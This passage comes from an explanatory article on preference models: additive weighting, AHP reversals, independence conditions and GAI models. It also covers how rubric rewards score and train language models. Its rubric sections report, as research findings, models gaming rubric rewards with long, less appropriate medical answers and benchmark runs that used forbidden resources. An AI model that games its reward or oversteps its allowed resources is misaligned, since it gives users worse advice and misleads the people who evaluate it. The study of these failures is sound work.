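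Tasks with known answers suggest that both kinds of method produce errors. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) cites an experiment in which SMART and swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite another in which the AHP was less accurate than a method similar to SMART, and a third in which the balanced scale improved the AHP's accuracy. The true ratio probably lies between the top and bottom of the table, but these tasks can't show where it lies for preferences.

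Trade-off questions also produce different weights depending on which attribute the analyst uses as a reference, so they aren't a neutral standard either. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people to make trade-offs between three attributes of an apartment. Using the most important attribute as the reference led to significantly different weights from using the least important one, and combining the two sets of questions reduced the bias. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 35 of 373 people gave trade-off answers that implied an attribute had no value. For example, an answer might imply that the highest salary is no better than the lowest, even though the person had chosen salary as an attribute that mattered.

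### When a new option reverses the old order

The AHP can also use pairwise ratios to score the options on each attribute. In its relative mode, the person compares the options with one another, and the analyst scales the scores on each attribute to add up to 1. In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding an option can then reverse the order of the existing options, even if the person changes none of their earlier answers.

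Their numbers work equally well for drinks. Suppose health, enjoyment and social acceptance have equal weights, and the person's ratios correspond to these points:

| Drink | Health | Enjoyment | Social acceptance | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Juice | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Soda | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Second brand of juice | 1 | 9 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

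Juice is the best of the original three. After the shop adds a second brand that is just as good in every way, water becomes the best.

This happens because the new juice raises the total points for enjoyment from 11 to 20, so each point is worth 1/20 of the total instead of 1/11. The total for health only rises from 11 to 12. Differences in enjoyment have shrunk much more than differences in health, but the weights have stayed the same. This is the range problem again, because the weights no longer match the scales. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) attributes such reversals to this missing link between scaling and weighting. If we multiply each attribute's weight by the ratio of its new total to its old one (20/11 for enjoyment, 12/11 for health and 27/18 for social acceptance), juice moves back ahead of water.

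Belton and Gear suggested dividing each score by the highest score on the attribute instead of by the sum. Adding a copy of juice then has no effect, because it doesn't change the highest score. But a new drink twice as enjoyable as juice would halve the old drinks' enjoyment scores, and water would overtake juice again. Saaty and Luis Vargas published a counterexample to the suggestion in 1984.

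The AHP's absolute mode avoids these reversals. The analyst defines grades for each attribute, such as "very healthy" and "unhealthy", and the person compares the grades once. Each drink then gets its own grade, so a new drink can't change the scores of the others. This effectively replaces comparisons between options with ratings on a fixed scale.

Saaty accepted that reversals happen in relative mode but argued that they can be legitimate. Something rare may lose its appeal when copies of it appear, so a method that never allowed reversals would misrepresent people who care about scarcity. On this view, the analyst should use relative mode when an option's value depends on the other options and absolute mode when it doesn't.

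Critics answer that people who care about scarcity can include it in the tree as an attribute. In the drinks example, the reversal came from the division by 20. Nobody asked whether a second brand makes juice less attractive, and the reversal would have happened even to someone who was delighted to have two brands to choose from. Pérez (1995), in *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, takes a middle position, arguing that the reversals don't invalidate the method but that analysts need to identify the situations it suits. The method doesn't seem to suit a program that recommends drinks from a changing menu, unless the person has said that the other drinks on the menu affect how much they want each one.

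## Preferences that a weighted tree cannot represent

The model can be wrong even when its weights mean exactly what the person intended, because some reasonable preferences don't fit a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

### Nested weights collapse into a list

A tree looks as though it could represent more than a list of attributes. Suppose health has a weight of 0.6 and enjoyment 0.4, and health splits into sugar and vitamins with weights of 0.5 each. If each name stands for a drink's score on that attribute, the drink's total is:

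0.6 × (0.5 × sugar + 0.5 × vitamins) + 0.4 × enjoyment = 0.3 × sugar + 0.3 × vitamins + 0.4 × enjoyment

The right-hand side is a flat list of three weights. A tree of any depth can be reduced to such a list if every node takes a weighted sum of the nodes below it. Each attribute's weight in the list is the product of the weights on the path from the top of the tree to that attribute, and the list gives every option the same total as the tree.

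The tree can still help the people who fill it in. It keeps the total weight of health at 0.6 if the analyst later splits sugar into finer parts. Its layout also affects the weights people give. But nesting lets a model represent more preferences only if some node combines the scores beneath it in a way other than adding them, such as taking the lowest one.

### A preference for balance

Suppose a person scores drinks from 0 to 10 for health and enjoyment, in that order. They prefer a drink at (5, 5) to one at (10, 0) and also to one at (0, 10). If the weights are a for health and b for enjoyment, a weighted sum needs:

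5a + 5b > 10a, so b > a

5a + 5b > 10b, so a > b

Each weight would have to be larger than the other, which is impossible.

A curved value function for each attribute solves this. If scores of 0, 5 and 10 are worth 0, 8 and 10, the balanced drink gets 16 and the other two get 10. The model is still additive, but no longer linear. To find the curve, the analyst can ask the person whether going from 0 to 5 is worth more to them than going from 5 to 10.

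Without the curve, no weights can make a program choose the balanced drink at (4, 4) over both extreme drinks. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced drink always scores 4, while one of the extreme drinks scores at least 5.

### Effects that depend on each other

Suppose running scores 5 for safety. Rain alone or darkness alone lowers the score to 0, but running in the rain after dark scores −10 because the runner can't see the slippery patches. An additive model stores −5 for rain and −5 for darkness, so it predicts 5 − 5 − 5 = −5 for both together.

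No other pair of numbers would work, because in an additive model rain has to change the score by the same amount in daylight and in the dark. Here it lowers the score by 5 points in daylight and 10 in the dark. Curves don't help either, because each context is either present or absent. The Delft tree has the same limitation, because Krupskis adds context weights to an option's usual weight.

Fitted to all four ratings by least squares, the additive model predicts 6.25 for a dry run in daylight, −1.25 for rain alone, −1.25 for darkness alone and −8.75 for both. Every prediction is wrong by 1.25 points. Repeating the four questions a thousand times would reduce the effect of noise but not these errors.

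Whether the interaction is real depends on how the person uses the scale. Scores of 5, 0, 0 and −5 would put the four situations in the same order as 5, 0, 0 and −10. If the steps on the person's scale are unequal, the extra drop to −10 may come from the scale rather than from the danger. Statisticians call an interaction removable if rescaling the scores can get rid of it.

The Delft scale's lower limit of −10 can also create an interaction. If running in the dark already scores −10 for safety, rain cannot lower the score further, even if it makes the run more dangerous.

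Rescaling can't make an additive model fit a preference that reverses. If a person wants ice in their water on a hot day but not on a cold one, ice would need a positive value to explain the first preference and a negative value to explain the second, so these two comparisons rule out an additive model of ice and weather. The analyst can avoid the problem by asking how refreshing each drink is in today's weather, but then the person has to work out the interaction and give a new rating whenever the weather changes.

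### Strict priority and vetoes

Some people put one value strictly first. For example, a person might always pick the safer activity and consider enjoyment only when two activities are equally safe. If safety and enjoyment are each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights of 11 for safety and 1 for enjoyment produce the same choices, because one point of safety outweighs even a 10-point difference in enjoyment. With a third value of even lower priority, the weights could be 121, 11 and 1.

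Finer scales require more extreme weights. With steps of 0.1, the weight of safety has to be more than 100 times the weight of enjoyment. On a continuous scale, no weight is large enough, and the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no other formula that gives each option a single real number works either.

If such a formula existed, the most enjoyable activity at each level of safety would get a higher number than the least enjoyable one, with at least one fraction between them. The person prefers every activity at a higher safety level to every activity at a lower one, so the ranges of numbers for different levels couldn't overlap, and each level would have a fraction of its own. But all the fractions can be put in an endless list, and no such list can include every point on a continuous scale. There are therefore too few fractions for every safety level to have its own, so the formula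 can't exist.

Questionnaires use a limited number of scale points, so this theorem rarely matters in practice. Noise is a bigger problem. With a weight of 11 for safety, a one-point error in a safety rating outweighs everything the person said about enjoyment.

A veto rejects any option that falls below some minimum, whatever its other merits. An additive model can imitate a veto with a large penalty, such as −1,000 for any activity with a safety score below 3. A program using that model will then never pick such an activity if a safe one is available. But if every option fails, the model still ranks them by their other merits, whereas a veto treats them all alike.

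### When an additive model exists

The main requirement for an additive model is preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the person's preferences between options that differ only on that group don't depend on what the options have in common. For example, someone might prefer a drink rated 8 for health and 4 for enjoyment to one rated 6 and 7 when both cost €2. If health and enjoyment are preferentially independent of price, the person will also prefer the first drink when both cost €5. Mutual preferential independence means that every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others.

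Every additive model has this property, because whatever two options share cancels out. Debreu proved in 1960 that the reverse is also true if at least three attributes matter to the person, the person can rank all the options consistently, the attributes vary continuously, and a tiny change in an option never causes a jump in its ranking. Strict priority passes the independence test but fails the last condition, because the smallest loss of safety outweighs any amount of enjoyment.

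Ten attributes form 1,022 groups that leave out at least one attribute, far too many to test. A 1968 theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman reduces the groups to test to nine overlapping pairs of neighboring attributes on the list, such as health with enjoyment and enjoyment with price.

With only two attributes, independence does not guarantee that an additive model fits, so the analyst can also test the Thomsen condition. Suppose a person finds a drink at (2, 5) for health and enjoyment as good as one at (4, 3), and a drink at (4, 8) as good as one at (7, 5). In an additive model, they must then find (2, 8) as good as (7, 3), because adding the equations for the first two comparisons and canceling the shared terms gives this result.

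If all scores are above zero, multiplying them ranks options the same way as adding their logarithms. For example, the logarithm of health times enjoyment is the logarithm of health plus the logarithm of enjoyment. This equivalence fails when a score is zero, which acts as a veto because it makes the product zero whatever the other scores are.

Uncertain outcomes require a stronger condition, additive independence, which Peter Fishburn studied in the 1960s and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explained in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Suppose one coin toss gives a person either a healthy, delicious drink or one that is neither, and another gives them either a healthy but unpleasant drink or a delicious but unhealthy one. Both tosses offer a 50% chance of a healthy drink and a 50% chance of a delicious one, so an additive model gives them the same average score. The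 model can't represent someone who prefers the second toss because it guarantees something good, even if an additive model can rank all the drinks.

This matters for reinforcement learning, which raises a model's average reward. Suppose a rubric awards equal points for each criterion. A chatbot that meets every criterion half the time and none the other half has the same average reward as one that always meets half of them, but a patient might have good reason to prefer one over the other.

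### Which answers reveal the problem

An analyst can find these failures only by asking about the right combinations. Each scenario in the Delft studies had one context, so the answers couldn't show whether rain and darkness interact. To test for a preference for balance, the analyst has to compare a balanced option with the extremes.

In the running example, a ranking of the four situations can't show whether rain and darkness interact, because an additive model also fits that ranking. The analyst needs either ratings of all four situations or a comparison of two changes, such as whether rain makes running more dangerous in the dark than in daylight. To test for strict priority, the analyst can ask how much more enjoyable a run would have to be to make up for one point less safety. If the person answers that nothing could make up for it, a moderate weight on safety is wrong.

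One surprising answer may be a mistake, so the analyst should repeat the question. If the model keeps making the same error on the same combination, more comparisons or ratings will make the estimates of the best additive weights more precise but won't make an additive model correct.

### How weighted rubrics total their scores

Developers now use additive models to grade and train AI systems. A rubric lists criteria for a good response, and a language model judges which ones a response meets. A program then adds up the points for those criteria.

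*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses trees of this kind, with 8,316 requirements in total, to test whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers. The judge passes or fails each requirement at the ends of the branches, and every node above gets the weighted average of its children. Each tree therefore reduces to a single weighted sum, as it did for the drinks, and the final score is the weighted share of requirements met. If a branch counts for a quarter of the total and has five equally weighted requirements, each is worth 5%.

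Some requirements check whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results match the paper. Starace and colleagues included the first two kinds to give credit for partial progress, so a score of 40% could mean that an agent reproduced some of the results completely, or that it wrote most of the code and reproduced none. The benchmark also has two vetoes. A submission without a script to run its code gets 0 on all execution and result requirements, and the 10 runs out of 646 that used forbidden resources got an overall score of 0.

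HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses a flat list of criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric has 50 positive points. A response that earns 40 of them but loses 10 for harmful advice scores 60%, while a harmless response that earns 25 scores only 50%.

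Published descriptions differ on what happens to negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each negative score to 0, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages the scores first and then limits the average to between 0 and 1. With scores of −20% and 60%, the first method gives 30% and the second 20%. The first method also gives a useless answer and a dangerous one the same score of 0 if neither has a positive total.

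*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models using rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Two important criteria, or four optional ones, can therefore make up for missing an essential one. In another version, which had the best results overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret.

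Even equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because of the range problem from the last section. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score how confident they are that a response meets each criterion. Suppose meeting the first criterion raises the judge's score by 25 points on average, and meeting the second or third raises it by 5. A response that meets only the first then beats one that meets only the other two, by 25 points to 10.

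Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same average effect made the rankings worse. On one data set, the share of groups of responses that the rewards ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the rescaling also magnified noise. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses, which gave the best rankings of the methods they tested. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so their result shows how to recover a simple count from noisy scores and doesn't establish whether people's preferences follow that count.

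Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that responses can get the same total by meeting different criteria. They use a model from educational testing that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it distinguishes good responses from poor ones. In the standard form of that model, the quality estimate still depends on which criteria a response meets only through a weighted sum, with more weight for criteria that distinguish responses better. The model can improve the weights, but it doesn't let one criterion change the importance of another.

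### What a model learns from a weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when a language model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics with a weighted sum as the reward, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed on by doctors and not used in training, such as whether a response clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

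They also trained models with other rewards. One kept the original criteria but sorted them into groups, and a response got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. Their own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes a response fail the whole group.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
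|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The model trained on the weighted sum covered more of the criteria but gave less appropriate advice. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both.

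Grouping criteria changes how much a model gains by improving on each one. Suppose a model meets each of two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. In a sum with equal weights, a small improvement on any of the three raises the expected score by the same amount. If the three form a group, the model gets credit only when it meets all of them. If it meets each independently, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%. Improving on the hard criterion then raises the expected score 4.5 times as much as improving on an easy one by the same number of percentage points.

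Changing the weights didn't help. We would expect this if the problem is the tree's structure, but only one alternative set of weights was tested, and another might work. Changing how the criteria combined recovered about a third of the loss. Every trained model in the table still gave less appropriate advice than the original.

Part of the loss may also come from missing criteria. The doctors' criteria penalized burying a referral in a long answer, but the training rubrics often didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues, who reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026, blamed rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. The effect also varied by task. In a separate test, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Language models judged all these answers, so the results don't directly show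 what doctors or patients would prefer.

### Vetoes, limits and dependencies

Several other methods use vetoes. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the total by zero if a response breaks any rule against exploiting the reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, removes credit for both the answer and the positive criteria if the judge confirms a serious mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more.

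Vetoes amplify the effect of judging errors. Suppose a response is perfect, but the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each of five essential criteria. If the errors are independent, the response has a 23% chance of scoring zero. If the score were a sum, each error would remove only that criterion's points.

A veto can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. These methods usually generate several responses to a prompt and train the model towards the ones with higher rewards, which is impossible if every response gets zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when all the criteria were merged into one group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets.

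A softer approach reduces credit without removing it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, link criteria that depend on each other. For example, a response shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. When one criterion depends on another, the adjusted probability that a response meets it is:

q = p × (m + (1 − m) × λ)

Here p is the judge's estimate for the dependent criterion, m is the probability that the response meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. Suppose the judge is 90% confident that the response uses evidence well but 30% confident that its facts are right. With λ at 0.2, the adjusted probability is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 40%. The program then takes the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, using the usual weights.

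Lv and colleagues trained each of two language models with this softer method, with a plain weighted sum, and with strict vetoes. On 500 HealthBench conversations, the model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.9, 56.7 and 54.6, in that order, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.5, 54.1 and 53.0. Vetoes did slightly worse than the sum, whereas strict groups did better than the sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The methods grouped criteria differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. In that paper, giving partial credit within groups also worked about as well as requiring every criterion to be met, which suggests that linking criteria can help without strict vetoes.

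In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) use a reward that can go beyond a weighted sum by including vetoes, interactions between pairs of criteria, and saturation, which makes further improvement on one criterion add less and less. Saturation alone keeps the model additive because it only curves a criterion's value function, but vetoes and interactions make the model non-additive. One veto gives a response zero if it praises the user's question or its own quality. The trained model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Huang and colleagues say their rubric against exploiting the reward made training more stable, but they don't report separate tests of saturation or the interactions, so we can't tell how much these contributed.

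### Combining some preferences by a soft minimum

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a compromise between adding preferences and letting the worst one decide. An AI system that combines a person's preferences would add up some of them and take a soft minimum of others, particularly preferences about the kind of person they want to be. A common formula for the soft minimum of two scores is:

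softmin(u, v) = −log(e^(−u) + e^(−v))

Scores of 5 and 5 give a result of 4.3, while scores of 10 and 0 give almost exactly 0. Raising one of the 5s to 10 increases the result only to 5.0, because the other score still limits it.

On its own, the soft minimum ranks options the same way as an additive model with the value function −e^(−u) for each score, so it is another way to represent a preference for balance. A model that adds other scores to the soft minimum can represent preferences that an additive model cannot. For example, if the total is enjoyment plus the soft minimum of health and safety, the amount of enjoyment the person would give up for a point of health depends on how safe the option is, which violates preferential independence.

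Armstrong argues that people care more about not losing something important than about getting as much as possible of everything. He suggests that most people would find a totalitarian takeover terrible even if they became richer as compensation. He accepts that starting with just these two ways of combining preferences is somewhat arbitrary, and he would let a person's views about their own preferences change the method.

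The soft minimum also needs a meaningful zero point for each scale, which a sum doesn't. Adding 5 to every option's health score leaves a sum's ranking unchanged, but it can make safety the lowest score instead of health. Comparisons that identify only the gaps between scores can't supply the zero points. Armstrong suggests setting zero at what the person considers the status quo. Ratings relative to that point would help, as would asking whether plenty of one thing could make up for a lack of another.

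### The case for simple sums

A model can have the wrong structure and still predict well, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights aren't chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible. For example, the analyst may put the scores on a common scale and give every attribute the same weight.

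In one of Dawes's examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave them. An equally weighted sum of the students' test scores, earlier grades and the quality of their previous college correlated 0.48 with those faculty ratings. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which attributes matter but worse at combining them consistently.

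Sums can even approximate interactions. Dawes describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which the value of a shape depended on three attributes x, y and z through the formula xy + yz + xz, which contains only interactions. An equally weighted sum of the attributes still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value. This is plausible, because the correlation between x + y + z and the formula is also 0.97 if each attribute takes whole numbers from 1 to 7 equally often.

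A sum works here because more of each attribute is always better, so the interactions change only how much better. It does badly when an attribute's effect reverses. Suppose hot and cold days are equally common, and a person likes ice on hot days as much as they dislike it on cold days. An additive model of ice and weather can't predict whether that person wants ice.

A sum with a high correlation can also fail when a system is optimized to maximize it. Dawes's committee chose among students who hadn't tailored themselves to the formula. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a language model to increase its reward, so rare combinations with high totals but poor quality become more common. The same sum could therefore be accurate enough to help someone choose among three drinks but not to train a chatbot.

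But simple sums are easier to inspect. A person who disagrees with a recommendation can see which attribute contributed most and change its weight. If a judge instead gave a single score for the whole rubric, the person would have to trust the judge's explanation of how it combined the criteria.

Developers can also test a sum before training on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning something from the rubric without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Rephrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so removing the advice barely affected the reward.

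## Richer preference models and the questions they need

A model that can represent more kinds of preference has more numbers to estimate. Suppose a drink has five attributes with three levels each, and the analyst ignores the overall constant. An additive model then has 10 free numbers, two per attribute, because one level of each attribute can serve as its zero. Letting every pair of attributes interact adds 2 × 2 = 4 numbers for each of the 10 pairs, for a total of 50. A full table, with a separate score for each of the 243 combinations, has 242 free numbers because one combination can serve as the zero.

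With ten such attributes, the counts are 20, 200 and 59,048. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, count one fewer for a full table, because the unit of the scores is arbitrary as well as the constant. Each free number takes at least one exact numerical answer to determine, and more if the answers are noisy or are only choices. Nobody will answer 59,048 questions, so practical models lie somewhere between the sum and the full table.

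### Sums over groups of attributes

Most attributes probably don't interact with most others. The effect of ice depends on the weather, but there is no obvious reason why a euro should matter more on a hot day. A model with generalized additive independence (GAI) puts attributes that interact into the same group, gives each combination within a group its own score, and adds up the groups. The groups can overlap. If the effect of ice depends on both the drink and the weather, for example, the model could be:

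total = u₁(drink, ice) + u₂(ice, weather) + u₃(price)

If only three of the ten pairs of attributes interact, the five-attribute model needs 10 + 3 × 4 = 22 numbers instead of 50.

Bacchus and Grove use health and wealth to show why groups are needed. In their example, a person assigns 5 to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. A gamble that makes all four outcomes equally likely is worth 2 on average, while a coin toss between both and neither is worth 2.5. An additive model would treat the two gambles as equally good, like the two coin tosses for drinks in the last section, but a model with health and wealth in one group can give them different values.

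The condition for a GAI model extends additive independence from single attributes to groups. If two gambles give the same probabilities to the combinations of values within every group, the person must find them equally good. Fishburn proved in 1967 that this condition holds exactly when utility is a sum of terms, one for each group.

To find the groups, the analyst can draw a graph that connects two attributes if, with everything else fixed, the person cares whether particular levels of the two occur together. Each group is a set of attributes that are all connected to one another, with no other attribute connected to all of them. Bacchus and Grove point out that this can produce larger groups than necessary. If three attributes interact only in pairs, they are all connected, so the method puts them in a single group. With three levels per attribute, that group needs 26 numbers, although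 18 would be enough.

### Local questions and whole outcomes

The scores in a GAI model have no meaning on their own. Suppose u₁ is 10 for iced water and 5 for plain water. We could subtract 5 from u₁ whenever there is ice, add 5 whenever there isn't, and make the opposite changes to u₂. Every total would stay the same, but u₁ would now be 5 for iced water and 10 for plain water. An analyst therefore can't fill in u₁ by asking "How good is iced water?" without mentioning the weather.

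Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, avoid this problem by asking about gambles between outcomes that specify every attribute. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, object that people can't be expected to compare outcomes with more than a handful of attributes. Most questions in their procedure mention only a few attributes.

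The analyst chooses a default outcome, such as plain water on a cold day for €2. For each group of attributes, they then find the best and worst combinations while the other attributes stay at their defaults. These combinations are the group's anchors. The table shows the anchors for one imaginary person, whose scale runs from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 10 for the best.

| Group | Best anchor | Score | Worst anchor | Score |
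|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink and ice | Plain juice | 6 | Iced water | 1 |
| Ice and weather | Ice on a hot day | 8 | Ice on a cold day | 1 |
| Price | €1 | 5 | €3 | 3 |

A local question places another combination between its group's worst and best anchors: "On a cold day, what chance of plain juice, with iced water otherwise, would be as good to you as iced juice for certain?" The question has to mention the weather, because weather shares a group with ice, but it can leave out the price, which shares no group with the drink or the ice. If the person answers 20%, iced juice is a fifth of the way from the worst anchor to the best.

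To convert this into points, the analyst needs the scores in the table, which come from questions about whole outcomes. Iced juice on a cold day scores 1 + 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 2. The model can now also score iced juice on a hot day, which the person has never judged:

2 (iced juice, cold day) + 8 (iced water, hot day) − 1 (iced water, cold day) = 9

Subtracting the last term prevents the model from counting the ice twice.

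Both kinds of question are necessary. Local answers give positions within a group, but a fifth of the way up the group's range is worth 1 point for drink and ice and only 0.4 for price. Without whole-outcome questions, a program couldn't tell whether juice is worth an extra euro. This is the range problem from swing weighting, applied to groups instead of single attributes. An analyst who asked only about whole outcomes would have to describe every attribute in every question. Braziunas and Boutilier's procedure needs at most two whole-outcome questions per group, the same number an additive model needs per attribute.

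A program that is allowed to recommend nothing would also need the person's neutral level, because zero on this scale marks only the worst outcome.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested the local questions on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and almost 62 billion possible cars. The model had 13 groups of at most five attributes and 378 numbers. The program asked simulated users whether they preferred a combination to a particular gamble, instead of asking for exact probabilities. It took about a second to choose each question, based on how much the answer was likely to improve its recommendation. After 50 questions, the recommended car's shortfall from the best one had fallen by at least half. Choosing the combinations at random reduced the shortfall by at most 20%, even after 100 questions.

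The simulated users never made mistakes, and the program had the groups and the anchors' scores from the start. Real users would also have to think about probabilities, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments showed how much people's answers about gambles can depend on the question. The test shows that a program doesn't need all 378 numbers to make a good recommendation, but not that people can answer the questions well.

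### Conditional comparisons without strengths

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, needs no numbers. Craig Boutilier and colleagues described this model in detail in 2004. It stores comparisons that hold "other things being equal", and the order of an attribute's levels can depend on other attributes. Here is a small example:

- Juice is better than water.
- On a hot day, ice is better than no ice.
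- On a cold day, no ice is better than ice.

Three comparisons are enough to represent the reversal between hot and cold days, which an additive model of ice and weather can't represent. A program finds the best drink by checking the weather and taking the best level of each attribute for that weather, which gives iced juice on a hot day. It can also rank two drinks if a series of steps, each improving one attribute, leads from one to the other. On a hot day, plain juice is better than plain water, and iced juice is better than plain juice, so iced juice is better than plain water.

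But if the shop has only plain juice and iced water on that hot day, the program can't recommend either. Each drink is better on one attribute, and the person has never compared the advantage of juice with the advantage of ice. Someone who cares much more about ice would give the same three answers as someone who cares much more about juice. A graded answer such as "much better" wouldn't help, because the model can't represent it. The analyst would have to ask about the trade-off and use a model that can represent the answer.

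Some complete rankings don't fit a CP-net. Suppose a person wants ice in juice but not in water, and prefers juice if there is ice but water if there isn't. The preferences for ice and drink depend on each other, forming a loop. The simplest CP-nets, which have efficient methods for finding the best option, don't allow such loops. According to *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, CP-nets without loops can't represent most complete rankings, whereas GAI models can represent complete rankings.

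### Trees that score regions

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses reward trees, in which each situation follows one path, with a yes-or-no test at every fork, and gets the score of the leaf it reaches. The Delft students' weighted trees instead add up the effects on all the branches.

A reward tree can easily represent the interaction between rain and darkness. Testing for rain and darkness gives four leaves, which can hold the safety scores of 5, 0, 0 and −10 exactly. But a tree is an inefficient way to represent a sum. The additive model with five three-level attributes needs 10 numbers, while a reward tree that gives the same totals can need 243 leaves.

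Bewley and Lecue fit such trees to comparisons between runs, which are recordings of an agent attempting a task. A person watches two runs and marks which is better and how clearly. The program then carries out four steps:

1. It converts each answer into a score gap, using the normal curve from Thurstone's model, and finds a score for every run by least squares.
2. It divides each run's score evenly among the run's time steps, since the person hasn't said which moments were good. A leaf's score is the average over all the time steps that fall into it.
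3. It tries splitting each leaf at every available threshold, such as "speed of at least 0.5", and keeps the split that most reduces the squared error. It repeats this until the tree reaches a maximum size.
4. It removes the splits in reverse order and keeps the tree that best predicts the original comparisons, after a penalty for each leaf.

For example, suppose two runs of ten steps score 5 and −5. The first spends eight steps near the target and two far away, and the second does the opposite. The "near" leaf gets (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.3, and the "far" leaf gets −0.3. Adding up the leaf scores over each run gives 1.8 and −1.8, so the order is right but the gap has shrunk from 10 to 3.6.

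After updating the tree, the program requests more comparisons, prioritizing runs that may score high, including runs whose scores are uncertain. It then repeats the four steps.

The researchers tried this on four simulated tasks, using 600 to 620 comparisons for each, which would take a person about an hour. They first generated the comparisons from each task's true reward. Agents trained with the resulting trees balanced a pendulum and drove a car to a goal as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but did slightly worse at landing a spacecraft and finding food in a maze with lava. When 62 people gave the answers instead, the pendulum and spacecraft agents did almost as well as before, but the maze and car agents failed.

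The failures seem to come from the second step. In the maze, most runs that reached the upper third went on to find the food, so the tree scored the whole upper third highly, and the agent gained nothing by going further. The car always started facing right, and most of the successful runs drove straight ahead, so the tree penalized leaving a narrow strip and in places rewarded facing away from the goal. Comparisons of whole runs couldn't show which part of a run the person liked. Comparisons of shorter clips or single situations might have.

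In another experiment, one person compared runs while the agent was still learning. The researchers first stopped updating the tree too early. The resulting tree for the spacecraft rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When the researchers instead spread the same number of comparisons over a longer part of training, the new tree penalized descending too fast, and the agent landed softly. The later comparisons could correct behavior that hadn't appeared in the earlier runs.

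### A learned rule for each feature

People often simplify information before comparing options. When deciding which patient should get a kidney, someone may care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns such simplifying rules from comparisons. The model turns each feature of a patient into points, adds up the points, and converts the difference between two patients' totals into the probability of a choice, using a fixed formula such as Bradley-Terry. The rule for one feature can also depend on another, which the researchers call the context.

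They derive the model from axioms about choice probabilities:

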